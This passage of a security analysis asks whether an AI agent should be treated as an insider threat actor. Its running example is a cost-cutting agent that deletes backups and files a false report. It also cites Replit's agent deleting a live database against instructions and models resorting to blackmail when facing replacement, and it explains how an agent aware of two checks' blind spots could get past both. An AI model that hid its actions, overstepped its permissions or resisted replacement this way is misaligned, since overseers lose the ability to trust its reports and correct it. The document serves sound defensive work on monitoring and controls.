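Intent is the main difficulty. The cost-cutting agent sought a lower bill, which matches none of the aims on NIST's scale, but its false report resembles what an adversary concerned about detection would do, and that concern begins at the scale's moderate level. One assessor could rate the agent's intent as moderate because it concealed what it did, while another could refuse to rate it because its goal isn't on the scale.

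### Does intent need a mental state?

Under Duff's legal account of intent, a person intends an outcome if they want it, believe an act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) applies this account to simple learning agents. Reward can stand in for wanting, but it is harder to show that an agent with no model of the world has beliefs, and the paper acknowledges that it may be "stretching belief too far". An agent that writes out a plan is a better candidate for intent, although its written reasoning may not be what caused the action.

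*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines intention in a way that a team can test through behaviour. An agent intended an outcome if some other action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause that outcome too. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he wouldn't light the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire, so the loss of the car was a side effect.

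The same reasoning works for the cost-cutting agent:

- **Removing the files:** If the files were going to disappear from storage anyway, the bill would fall and the agent would have no reason to delete them. It therefore intended to remove them.
- **Losing the ability to restore records:** Suppose the files were going to become corrupted but would still cost money to store. The agent would still delete them, so this loss was a side effect.
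- **Misleading the company:** If managers were going to believe the backups were safe anyway, the agent wouldn't need a false report. It intended the deception, unless the report was itself a mistake.

So the agent intended the deletion, and probably the deception, but not the harm. Ward and colleagues also mention a broader legal idea, indirect intent, which includes the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends. If the agent knew that the company would be unable to restore its records, it indirectly intended the harm as well.

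By contrast, the agent that misread a date intended to delete old backups and didn't know that these were last month's, so it didn't intend to delete recent ones. Ward and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a man plans to kill his uncle but, on the way there, accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. The man didn't intend that death, because intent depends on what the agent believes.

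Behaviour is evidence of intent, but not proof. Ward and colleagues show that their behavioural definition of intent matches the one based on beliefs if the agent reliably makes the best choice for its goals as circumstances change, but real agents make mistakes. Goal-directed behaviour is still enough for a threat model, because a security team needs to predict what an agent will do next. A court deciding on punishment may reasonably ask for more.

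### Two checks and an agent that knows them

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows why the label can matter. A company runs every action its agent proposes through two independent checks, each of which misses 10% of harmful actions. If the harmful actions are random errors, 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1%, of them get past both checks.

An agent that can pick its actions from the 1% that both checks miss gets through every time. A third check of the same quality would cut the random errors that get through to 0.1%, but it wouldn't stop this agent as long as it could still find an action that all three miss.

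How much the label matters depends on what the agent knows. If it knows the weaknesses of only one check, it gets past that one and has a 10% chance of getting past the other. If it knows neither check's weaknesses, it succeeds 1% of the time, as a random error would, and needs about 100 attempts on average to succeed once. The 99 or so failures should attract attention.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) gives a real example of the same problem. A sender can attach a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, so that the receiver can detect accidental corruption. A checksum doesn't stop an intelligent adversary, who can change the message and calculate a new checksum to match. To prevent that, the sender needs a message authentication code, which also depends on a secret key.

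The comparison with random errors slightly misrepresents ordinary software, though. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) explains that software failures are systematic, meaning they have a definite cause and continue until someone changes the design. An agent that always misreads dates in the same way could also get past both checks every time, if that error fell in the 1%. Once the company closes that gap, the improved checks will keep catching the date error, but an agent with an aim may look for another gap.

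### Motives, blame and ordinary faults

Martin and Mercer favour the insider analogy but object to attributing human motives to models. They write that misleading output "does not signify deceitful intent or scheming", because language models lack consciousness or self-awareness in the human sense. They apply this to GPT-4's simulated insider trading, suggesting that the model failed to infer, as most people would, that management's disapproval meant it shouldn't trade. This may explain the trade, but not why the model then hid its reason from its manager.

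The law firm DLA Piper also denies that models have human-like intent, but in *Agentic misalignment when AI becomes the insider threat* (2025) it tells companies to monitor their human and AI agents for ethical breaches. People can therefore disagree about what goes on inside a model and still support the same precautions. Many readers will still take "threat actor" to imply malice, as the STIX definition does, so a team that uses the term for an AI should state that the term means only that the AI pursues an aim.

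A more practical concern is that the label could shift blame from people to the model. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) asks whose mental state we should judge when a person hands a controversial decision to an AI to escape responsibility. In principle, naming a threat actor doesn't excuse anyone. A shop that lists burglars in its threat model can still be at fault for leaving the door unlocked.

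The risk of shifting blame is greater with an AI because it can't pay a fine and because, as Martin and Mercer find, there is no agreement on who should answer for what it does. An incident report on the missing backups could name the agent as the actor and omit that the company set the savings target, granted the permission and left the backups unprotected. The report should name both the agent and the people who made those decisions.

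Another objection is that most of these events are ordinary faults. Shah and Flynn (2026), in *Securing the future of AI agents*, report that Google DeepMind analysed a million coding-agent tasks and found that most of the events it flagged didn't stem from adversarial intent. Many came from misinterpretation or overeagerness to achieve the user's goal.

This is good evidence against assuming hostility, but misinterpretation and overeagerness are quite different. An agent that misinterprets an instruction is like the one that misread a date, while the cost-cutting agent was overeager and was pursuing an aim. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* similarly says that agents "need no independent agenda to cause damage".

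The category can also become too broad to guide anyone. Khlaaf criticises a risk framework for language models because its listed sources of hazard, such as "System Design", were too general to help anyone find hazards systematically. Pistillo and colleagues come close to the same problem when they group mistakes and odd responses with sabotage, and conclude that the insider risk from AI is "functionally indistinguishable" from the human kind. That grouping may be fine for deciding who needs oversight. But a team can't choose a defence until it separates an agent that misreads dates from one that hides deletions, so the term "threat actor" is useful only if it excludes mistakes like misreading a date.

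### How far does the insider analogy go?

An agent can pose an insider risk without being a threat actor. The US government's definition, which Pistillo and colleagues quote, covers insiders who do harm "wittingly or unwittingly". An employee who sends a confidential file to the wrong address is an unintentional insider, and so is the agent with the wrong date. Most of the existing rules apply only to "a person" or to personnel, so Pistillo and colleagues see a gap in them. Martin and Mercer suggest replacing "person" with "entity".

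Martin and Mercer also list five characteristics on which insiders differ. These separate the three versions of the deletion that involve the company's own agent:

| Characteristic | Injected invoice (a) | Cost-cutting agent (c) | Misread date (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentionality | Low, if the agent took the text for a genuine instruction | High | Low |
| External influence | High | None | None |
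| Covertness | Low, unless the hidden text asks for secrecy | High, because of the false report | Low |
| Timing of the harmful tendency | After deployment | Unclear: training or the savings target | Unclear |
| Access | Can delete backups | The same | The same |

Scoring each characteristic separately is more informative than applying a single "insider" label. It also allows for partial answers, since Martin and Mercer treat intentionality as a matter of degree.

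The analogy helps correct the mistake of treating a company's own AI as an outsider. *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* reports that security staff at AI companies often think this way, and imagine they can keep their AIs behind small, carefully locked-down systems. An AI that does an engineer's job will need much more access than that.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) goes further and calls the analogy "precise". It compares a misaligned agent to an employee who has sincerely absorbed a slightly wrong version of the organisation's goals, seems loyal and passes every audit. It concludes that no test before deployment can detect such an agent. That is true only because the survey defines the agent as one that behaves correctly in tests. Other misaligned agents may fail such tests, as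 the models in Anthropic's blackmail experiment did.

The analogy also breaks down in several ways:

- **Deterrence.** An agent has no career to lose and can't go to prison. Martin and Mercer redirect deterrence at the outsiders who might manipulate an AI. Threatening the agent itself could even backfire, since the prospect of replacement was enough to prompt harmful behaviour from some models in the blackmail experiment.
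- **Warning signs.** WorkOS's *AI agents are an insider-risk problem, not a perimeter-security one* (2026) points out that an agent has no grudge, debt or resignation date. Software that looks for disgruntled employees would probably have found nothing unusual about the cost-cutting agent.
- **Copies.** A company may run hundreds of copies of one model, and a tendency in one is likely to be in the others. A copy that reviews another copy's work is therefore a poor independent check. Martin and Mercer suggest using models from different vendors to check each other. Copies do make testing easier, because a team can put the same model through a scenario thousands of times.
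- **Retraining.** A developer can retrain a model, which nobody can do to an employee. But the company that deploys the model often can't do this itself, and retraining may fail. Martin and Mercer cite an experiment in which researchers trained models to be covertly malicious, and some of the deception survived further training meant to remove it.

Vetting can only partly be applied to AI models. A model has no criminal record, but Martin and Mercer compare its model card, which describes its purpose and test results, to a CV. They also suggest that a body such as the UK's AISI could keep records of wrongdoing by AI systems.

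### Should one team handle safety and security?

In its report on the state of agentic AI security, OWASP argues that organisations can no longer leave AI safety and AI security to separate teams once agents act on their own with live data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) dates the report to 3 June and quotes its co-lead, Ariel Fogel, as saying that most organisations deploy agents faster than they can govern them.

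OWASP's example, as Help Net Security describes it, is Replit's deleted database, where an attacker could have exploited the same permissions that the agent misused. Safety and security teams would therefore both want to restrict those permissions. This is a strong argument for sharing responsibility for permissions, but a weaker one for sharing the rest of the work, because looking for injected text and testing how an agent pursues a savings target require different skills.

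A year earlier, Lin and colleagues wanted to keep safety and security distinct so that each field could develop suitable methods. They define safety as preventing unintended harm and security as resisting deliberate attacks, and they place misaligned objectives under safety.

Their checksum example suggests classifying threats by whether they can adapt to a defense, rather than by whether anyone is malicious. A checksum fails against an adversary because the adversary can adapt to it, and a misaligned agent may adapt too. Their definitions group an agent that hides its deletions with accidental corruption, even though handling it may call for methods designed for adversaries. But Lin and colleagues also want an integrated approach to the two fields, and their argument is compatible with one team using both sets of methods.

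Khlaaf instead distinguishes safety, which protects the surroundings from a system, from security, which protects the system from its surroundings. On this view, threat modelling should not be the main method for assessing harm that an AI system causes. It belongs inside a broader safety assessment, because a threat is one kind of hazard.

This works well if the agent is the system and the backups are part of its surroundings. If the system is the company's whole network, the agent is inside it and neither description quite fits. Dishonest employees raise the same difficulty, and security teams have dealt with them anyway.

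### Planning for an actor without claiming there is one

Google DeepMind takes a middle position. Shah and Flynn describe a plan that treats untrusted agents as potential insider threats, in case a highly capable agent doesn't share the company's goals. They compare this to a driving instructor who trusts the student but keeps a second set of controls. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026), the company also says that truly dangerous autonomous agents don't exist yet, so its plan doesn't depend on finding one.

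*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines another plan of this type, a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) for a company called RobotCorp. Its premise is that the AI is misaligned, and its claim is that monitoring and other controls would detect the AI's harmful actions. This avoids the dispute about whether the AI is misaligned, although, according to the paper, some of the risks may never materialise if the AI has no motivation.

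The study also compares the RobotCorp case with official British guidance on human insiders and finds two surprising omissions. The case leaves out an AI that influences employees for the worse and one that gives a malicious outsider access to the company's data. So a team that treats the AI as an actor can still go wrong by overlooking the people involved.

The middle position is the most convincing of the three, because a company can act on it without settling what intent is. However, the company can't use clean logs to refute the assumption, since a capable agent might be hiding its behaviour, so a cautious team could keep adding controls indefinitely. It is better to limit the controls according to how much harm the agent could do. The assumption is justified for an agent that can delete a company's only backups, but hardly for one that can only suggest meeting times.

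The assumption also shouldn't carry over into an investigation. If the backups disappear, the agent's listing in the threat model as a possible threat actor is not evidence that it acted as one. Investigators would need evidence from the incident itself, such as a false report from the agent or a second attempt by another route. They would also need a copy of the agent to test.

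## Which defences change when the AI is treated as an actor?

Treating an AI agent as a possible actor changes a team's priorities more than its list of controls. Recoverable backups and limits on permissions work whether the harm starts with an attacker, a mistake or the agent. Filters that look for an attacker's text don't stop an agent that chose the harmful action itself. Controls that depend on the agent's own account of its work become much less reliable.

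The table shows whether commonly recommended controls would have worked in each of the four versions of the missing backups. "Yes" means the control would probably have worked, "Partly" means the result depends on details, and "No" means it would have made little or no difference. These ratings are judgements about one example, not test results.

| Control | Job | (a) Injected invoice | (b) Outsider's separate AI | (c) Cost-cutting agent | (d) Misread date |
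|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input filtering and provenance checks | Prevent | Partly | No | No | No |
| Refusal training | Prevent | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Instructions in the prompt | Prevent | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Least privilege | Prevent | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Least agency | Prevent | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Short-lived credentials | Prevent | Partly | Partly | No | No |
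| Isolation | Prevent | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Approval of the agent's summary | Prevent | Partly | No | No | No |
| Approval of the actual command | Prevent | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Second model as reviewer | Prevent | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Logs written by the agent | Detect | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Records from the storage service | Detect | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
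| Revocation | Limit | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Recoverable backups | Repair | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Filters, training and instructions

Input filtering scans what an agent reads for hidden or suspicious instructions. A provenance check tracks where each piece of data came from, so that untrusted data can't trigger an action. Either could have stopped the invoice in (a), but filters miss some attacks, and an agent that handles documents has to act on some of their contents.

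Neither helps with the cost-cutting agent in (c), because its savings target came from the company. In (d), the date was genuine data that the agent misread. A check on date formats would have helped, but that is ordinary data validation. In (b), the company's agent read nothing.

Refusal training teaches a model to recognise and decline harmful requests, which gives the agent a chance to reject the invoice. The cost-cutting agent received no harmful request. The company asked only for a lower bill, and the harm was in the agent's plan. Training could teach a model to reject plans like that, but the company would then be relying on the same judgement that failed. The agent in (d) saw nothing to refuse. In the outsider's case, the company has no say in how the AI was trained.

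An instruction such as "never delete a backup less than ninety days old" is easy to write and makes clear what the company wants. It might have been enough to stop the cost-cutting agent. But Replit's agent deleted a live database after its user had told it to change nothing without permission. The agent in (d) would have deleted the files even with the instruction, because it misjudged their age. In (a), the attacker's text may override the instruction.

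Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells controls for agents, says in an Agent Control Standard announcement that governance can't rely on "soft guardrails or wishful system prompts". He seems right about actions that can't be undone, but that is no reason to leave instructions out of the system prompt.

### Least privilege and least agency

The storage rule that blocks deletion of recent backups is an example of least privilege. It works in (a), (c) and (d), as long as the agent can't change the rule. It also works against the outsider in (b), unless the reused password belongs to an administrator who can switch the rule off.

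Least agency means giving an agent only as much freedom to act unprompted as its task needs. Two agents with the same permission to delete files can have very different amounts of agency if one deletes only what a schedule lists and the other decides what to delete.

The company could have applied least agency differently to each of its agents:

- **Injected invoice (a):** The agent can delete files only during a scheduled clean-up, so reading an invoice can't start a deletion.
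- **Cost-cutting agent (c):** The company asks for a list of possible savings and their consequences, then chooses among them.
- **Misread date (d):** The storage service deletes expired backups on a fixed schedule, and no model has to read the dates.

Software outside the agent has to enforce these limits, because otherwise they are only more instructions in the prompt. None of them affects the outsider's AI in (b).

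Least agency, which means limiting how much an agent decides for itself, matters more once the AI is treated as a possible threat actor. Restricting permissions limits what an agent can do with a bad plan, but limiting its agency also gives it less room to form one. The company told the cost-cutting agent what result to achieve but not how to achieve it, and the agent chose the deletion itself.

### Short-lived credentials and isolation

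OWASP recommends temporary credentials and "just-in-time" access, which gives an agent a tool only while it needs it. These measures mainly protect against theft and misuse between tasks. An expired password would have been useless to the outsider in (b), if the company's policy covered that account. The invoice in (a) would have failed if it had arrived while the agent had no permission to delete.

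The other two agents would have asked for access to do their assigned jobs and received it. A short-lived credential limits how long an agent can do damage, but deleting a set of backups may take only seconds.

Isolation has a similar limit. OWASP advises companies to run an agent's tools in sandboxes that can't reach sensitive systems, and to reset or destroy each sandbox after use. This suits an agent that writes and tests code. But a backup agent has to reach the backups, and a sandbox can't protect the files the agent's job requires it to change. Isolation could still help in (a) if the company separated the part that reads invoices from the part that manages storage, and in (b) if the storage was on a separate network.

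### When the agent describes its own work

Human approval works much better when the reviewer sees the actual command. The command would have exposed both the cost-cutting agent's plan and the deletion in (a), where the agent's summary might have been honest or might have followed the attacker's wording.

The misread date is harder to catch. An honest agent would believe the files had expired and say so. A reviewer who saw the command might notice the mistake, but might also misread 05/11 as 11 May. Approval does not stop the intruder in (b) if they reach the storage service directly.

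OWASP's playbook on human oversight recommends "AI-assisted explanation summaries" so that reviewers can decide faster, but when OWASP announced its agentic Top 10, it reported that confident, polished explanations had misled people into approving harmful actions. The recommendation is compatible with this finding if a system separate from the agent writes the summary from the agent's command and shows reviewers both, but the playbook doesn't specify who should write it.

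OWASP's advice on logs has the same weakness. For T8, the threat about untraceable actions, it recommends that AI-generated logs be cryptographically signed and impossible to alter. A signature can show which system wrote an entry and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the entry was true when it was written. A false report from the cost-cutting agent could therefore have a valid signature.

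The storage service's records would show the command, the files and the account in all four versions. They are better evidence of what happened than the agent's log, but the log is worth keeping for comparison. In (d), the agent would have logged that it deleted files it took to be expired, and the storage records would confirm the deletion. In (c), the log and the storage records would conflict, which would let an investigator discover the concealment. Investigators would also need an independent record of what the agent read to tell (a) from (c).

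*APS* (2026), a draft submitted to the body that develops internet standards, proposes keeping separate, linked records of the intent, the decision and the observed result. A false report is easier to find when the record of the result comes from the system that the agent changed.

OWASP recommends using a second model to review the agent's actions and flag significant departures from the agent's goals. The second model might flag an invoice as a strange reason to clear a backup store, or read the date correctly. It could also stop the cost-cutting agent if it sees the actual command. However, a copy of the same model may share the agent's tendencies, and extra checks reduce random errors much more reliably than they stop an agent that has learned what they miss.

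### Stopping the agent and restoring the data

Revocation, or withdrawing an agent's access, would have limited further losses in every version, but only once somebody had noticed the deletion. According to Aikido, the defences against rogue agents (ASI10) include sandboxing, behavioural monitoring and kill switches. A kill switch is valuable if an agent is leaking data slowly, but less useful if it finished deleting the backups overnight.

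Sending a stop order also doesn't prove that anything stopped. *Agent Control Delivery Evidence* (2026), another draft internet standard, distinguishes between receiving an instruction, enforcing it and observing its effect. If a company withdraws the backup agent's credential, it should check that the storage service now refuses that credential. It also has to consider any agents that received work from the backup agent. For this, *APS* proposes "cascade revocation", which withdraws delegated authority along with the original.

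Recoverable backups are the only control in the table that repairs the loss. The company could make deleted files recoverable for a month, or keep a second copy under an account the agent can't use. The copy helps in (b) only if the stolen password doesn't open that account too.

OWASP's playbooks recommend rollback only for an agent's memory. They don't mention restoring the systems that the agent has changed, even though rollback saved the Replit database.

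Deletion is unusually easy to plan for because a good backup undoes most of the harm. But once an agent has emailed a customer list to a stranger, nobody can make the list secret again, so a company has to rely much more on permissions and approval to prevent disclosure.

### OWASP's mitigations for T7 and T13

T7 covers misaligned and deceptive behaviour, and T13 covers rogue agents that attackers have introduced or compromised. T7's mitigations work only slightly better than T13's against the cost-cutting agent.

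| Mitigation | Listed for | Would it help with the cost-cutting agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Training models to refuse harmful tasks | T7 | Partly; the task itself was harmless |
| Policy restrictions | T7 and T13 | Yes, if software outside the agent enforces them |
| Human confirmation of high-risk actions | T7 | Yes, if the reviewer sees the command |
| Logging and behavioural monitoring | T7 and T13 | Partly; mostly after the deletion has begun |
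| Checks for consistency and truthfulness | T7 | Partly; they need independent facts |
| Red teaming | T7 and T13 | Partly; testers must try a tight savings target |
| Controlled hosting | T13 | No; nobody tampered with the agent |

The checks for consistency and truthfulness are the most specific to T7. OWASP suggests looking for mismatches between an agent's outputs and its expected reasoning, and using other models to verify what it says. But a verifying model that reads only "I compressed some old files" can't reliably tell that this is false. If it can also see the storage records, a simple comparison would reveal the falsehood without a model that detects lies. OWASP admits that work on this threat is at an early stage.

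For T13, OWASP points out that nobody has yet developed cryptographic attestation for language models. Attestation would prove that the running agent is the one the company approved. It would be valuable against a swapped or infected agent, but the cost-cutting agent would pass because it was the agent the company had approved.

OWASP's detailed advice on T7 is in a playbook whose stated goal is preventing "attackers from manipulating AI intent". It recommends tracking how often an agent tries to change its goals. The cost-cutting agent did not need to change its goal, because deleting the backups served the one it had been given. The playbook also recommends restricting tools, which would help, but it omits the human confirmation that OWASP lists for T7 elsewhere.

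The playbook for T13 has better advice on handling a misaligned agent. It advises teams to isolate a rogue agent along with its memory and communication history, revoke its privileges, watch for its return under another identity, and look for refused actions that a different agent later approved. The last check is a good way to notice an agent that keeps trying other routes to its goal, whoever set that goal. A team that follows OWASP's mapping from threats to playbooks would miss this advice for T7, so it should use the T13 playbook as well as the one mapped to T7.

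### The Agent Control Standard

The Agent Control Standard (ACS) addresses where a company should enforce its policies, which OWASP's mitigations barely cover. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* describes it as a way for agent platforms to expose points where a company can enforce safety policies at runtime. The standard's developers released version 0.1.0 in May 2026, and on 2 September OWASP announced that they had donated it to OWASP's AI security project.

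The standard relies on hooks. A hook is a step that the agent's host, meaning the software that runs the agent, carries out before or after an event. Fogel (2026), in *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*, explains that the host passes details of a proposed action to a separate "Guardian Agent", which decides what happens to it. With the backup agent, this would work as follows:

1. The agent calls its storage tool to delete some files.
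2. The host holds the call and sends the Guardian the tool's name, the file list and other context.
3. The Guardian applies the company's policy, such as a ban on deleting recent backups.
4. It returns one of five verdicts: allow, deny, modify, ask or defer.
5. The host applies the verdict and records it. If the call goes ahead, the host also reports the result.

The Guardian checks the action, so the same rule can block the deletion in (a), (c) and (d). It doesn't monitor the outsider's AI in (b), which runs on somebody else's software. The Guardian needn't be an AI. *Add adapters/ with Claude Code, Cursor, and NAT reference implementations* (bar-capsule, 2026) connects three agent products to an example Guardian that follows fixed rules. In one test, the Guardian rejected a call, and a counter confirmed that the function never ran. This shows that the mechanism can block an action, but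 not that a company's policy will cover the right actions.

The May 2026 draft of the Agent Control Standard defines sixteen hooks and requires a core set, including checks before and after each tool call. Hooks for memory and helper agents are only recommended, so a buyer should ask which ones a product supports. The core also links each log entry to the previous one with a cryptographic hash, so that later changes to the log can be detected. The log is more useful than the agent's own report because it includes the tool calls the agent made.

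Most of the optional parts are more useful against outsiders. One labels data with its origin, which helps in the invoice case. Another keeps a live inventory of the agent's models and tools, so the Guardian can refuse a banned component. The cost-cutting agent used trusted data and approved components, so the mandatory checks on tool calls matter most there. The draft also allows a declaration of intent that nobody can change during the session, but deleting backups is arguably consistent with the intent to cut storage costs.

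According to bar-capsule's work on the example code, the standard's default when the Guardian doesn't answer is to let the action proceed and record that it did. A company has to opt in to refusing instead. This default keeps agents working through an outage, but it is a poor choice for permanent deletions. bar-capsule's set-up tool for one product refuses by default at the checks that come before an action. Microsoft's separate Agent Control Specification, also abbreviated to ACS, is designed to fail closed, meaning that it blocks the action when a check breaks down.

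The review of bar-capsule's code also showed that two checks can share a mistake. The first tests passed even though the messages didn't follow the specification, because the example Guardian expected the same wrong format. After a reviewer noticed this, bar-capsule added tests against the specification itself. The reviewer also pointed out that a check that runs after an action can't undo it.

The standard is still new, and at its launch the rules for agent identity and short-lived credentials were still being developed separately. The project's Agent Control Standard overview also promises that companies will know what an agent did "and why". The records can provide good evidence of what the agent did, but the reason will be less certain if the explanation comes from the agent.

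### Costs and an order of priority

Each check before an action delays it. A fixed rule is usually quick, a second model takes longer, and a person may not answer until the next morning. The delay hardly matters for a monthly clean-up, but it could make an agent useless for responding to a network failure.

Approval also uses up people's attention. If an agent proposes 200 storage actions a day and a reviewer spends one minute on each, the review takes more than three hours, and the reviewer will probably stop reading carefully long before the end. If four of those actions are permanent deletions and only those need approval, the review takes four minutes. OWASP similarly recommends automating low-risk approvals and limiting the number of requests. The company should decide which actions are low-risk, since an agent trying to avoid review has a reason to describe its actions as low-risk.

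Recovery requires more storage. A company that keeps daily backups for ninety days and makes deleted ones recoverable for another thirty stores 120 days of backups, a third more than before. Under least agency, an agent that can only suggest savings leaves somebody else to carry them out, which for some jobs removes most of the reason for having an agent.

An organisation that can't do everything could work in this order:

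1. Keep a recoverable copy of important data where no agent can delete it, and practise restoring it.
2. Have the systems themselves refuse the most damaging actions, and remove permissions and freedom that the agent's job doesn't need.
3. Collect records from the systems the agent changes, and compare them with its reports.
4. Require approval for the few remaining actions that nobody can undo, and show the reviewer the actual command.
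5. Test that revoking the agent's access works, including for agents it has delegated to.
6. Add input filtering and provenance checks.
7. Add a second model as a reviewer, preferably from a different developer.

Clear instructions in the prompt are easy enough to include from the start. The order of the other defences depends on the agent. Permissions should come first for an agent that handles secrets, because a backup can't reverse a leak. Filtering should move up to third place for an agent that reads messages from strangers, since attacks account for most of the clear cases of harm in real use. A company that planned only for attackers might put filtering even higher, and would have much less reason to check the agent's reports against the storage records.
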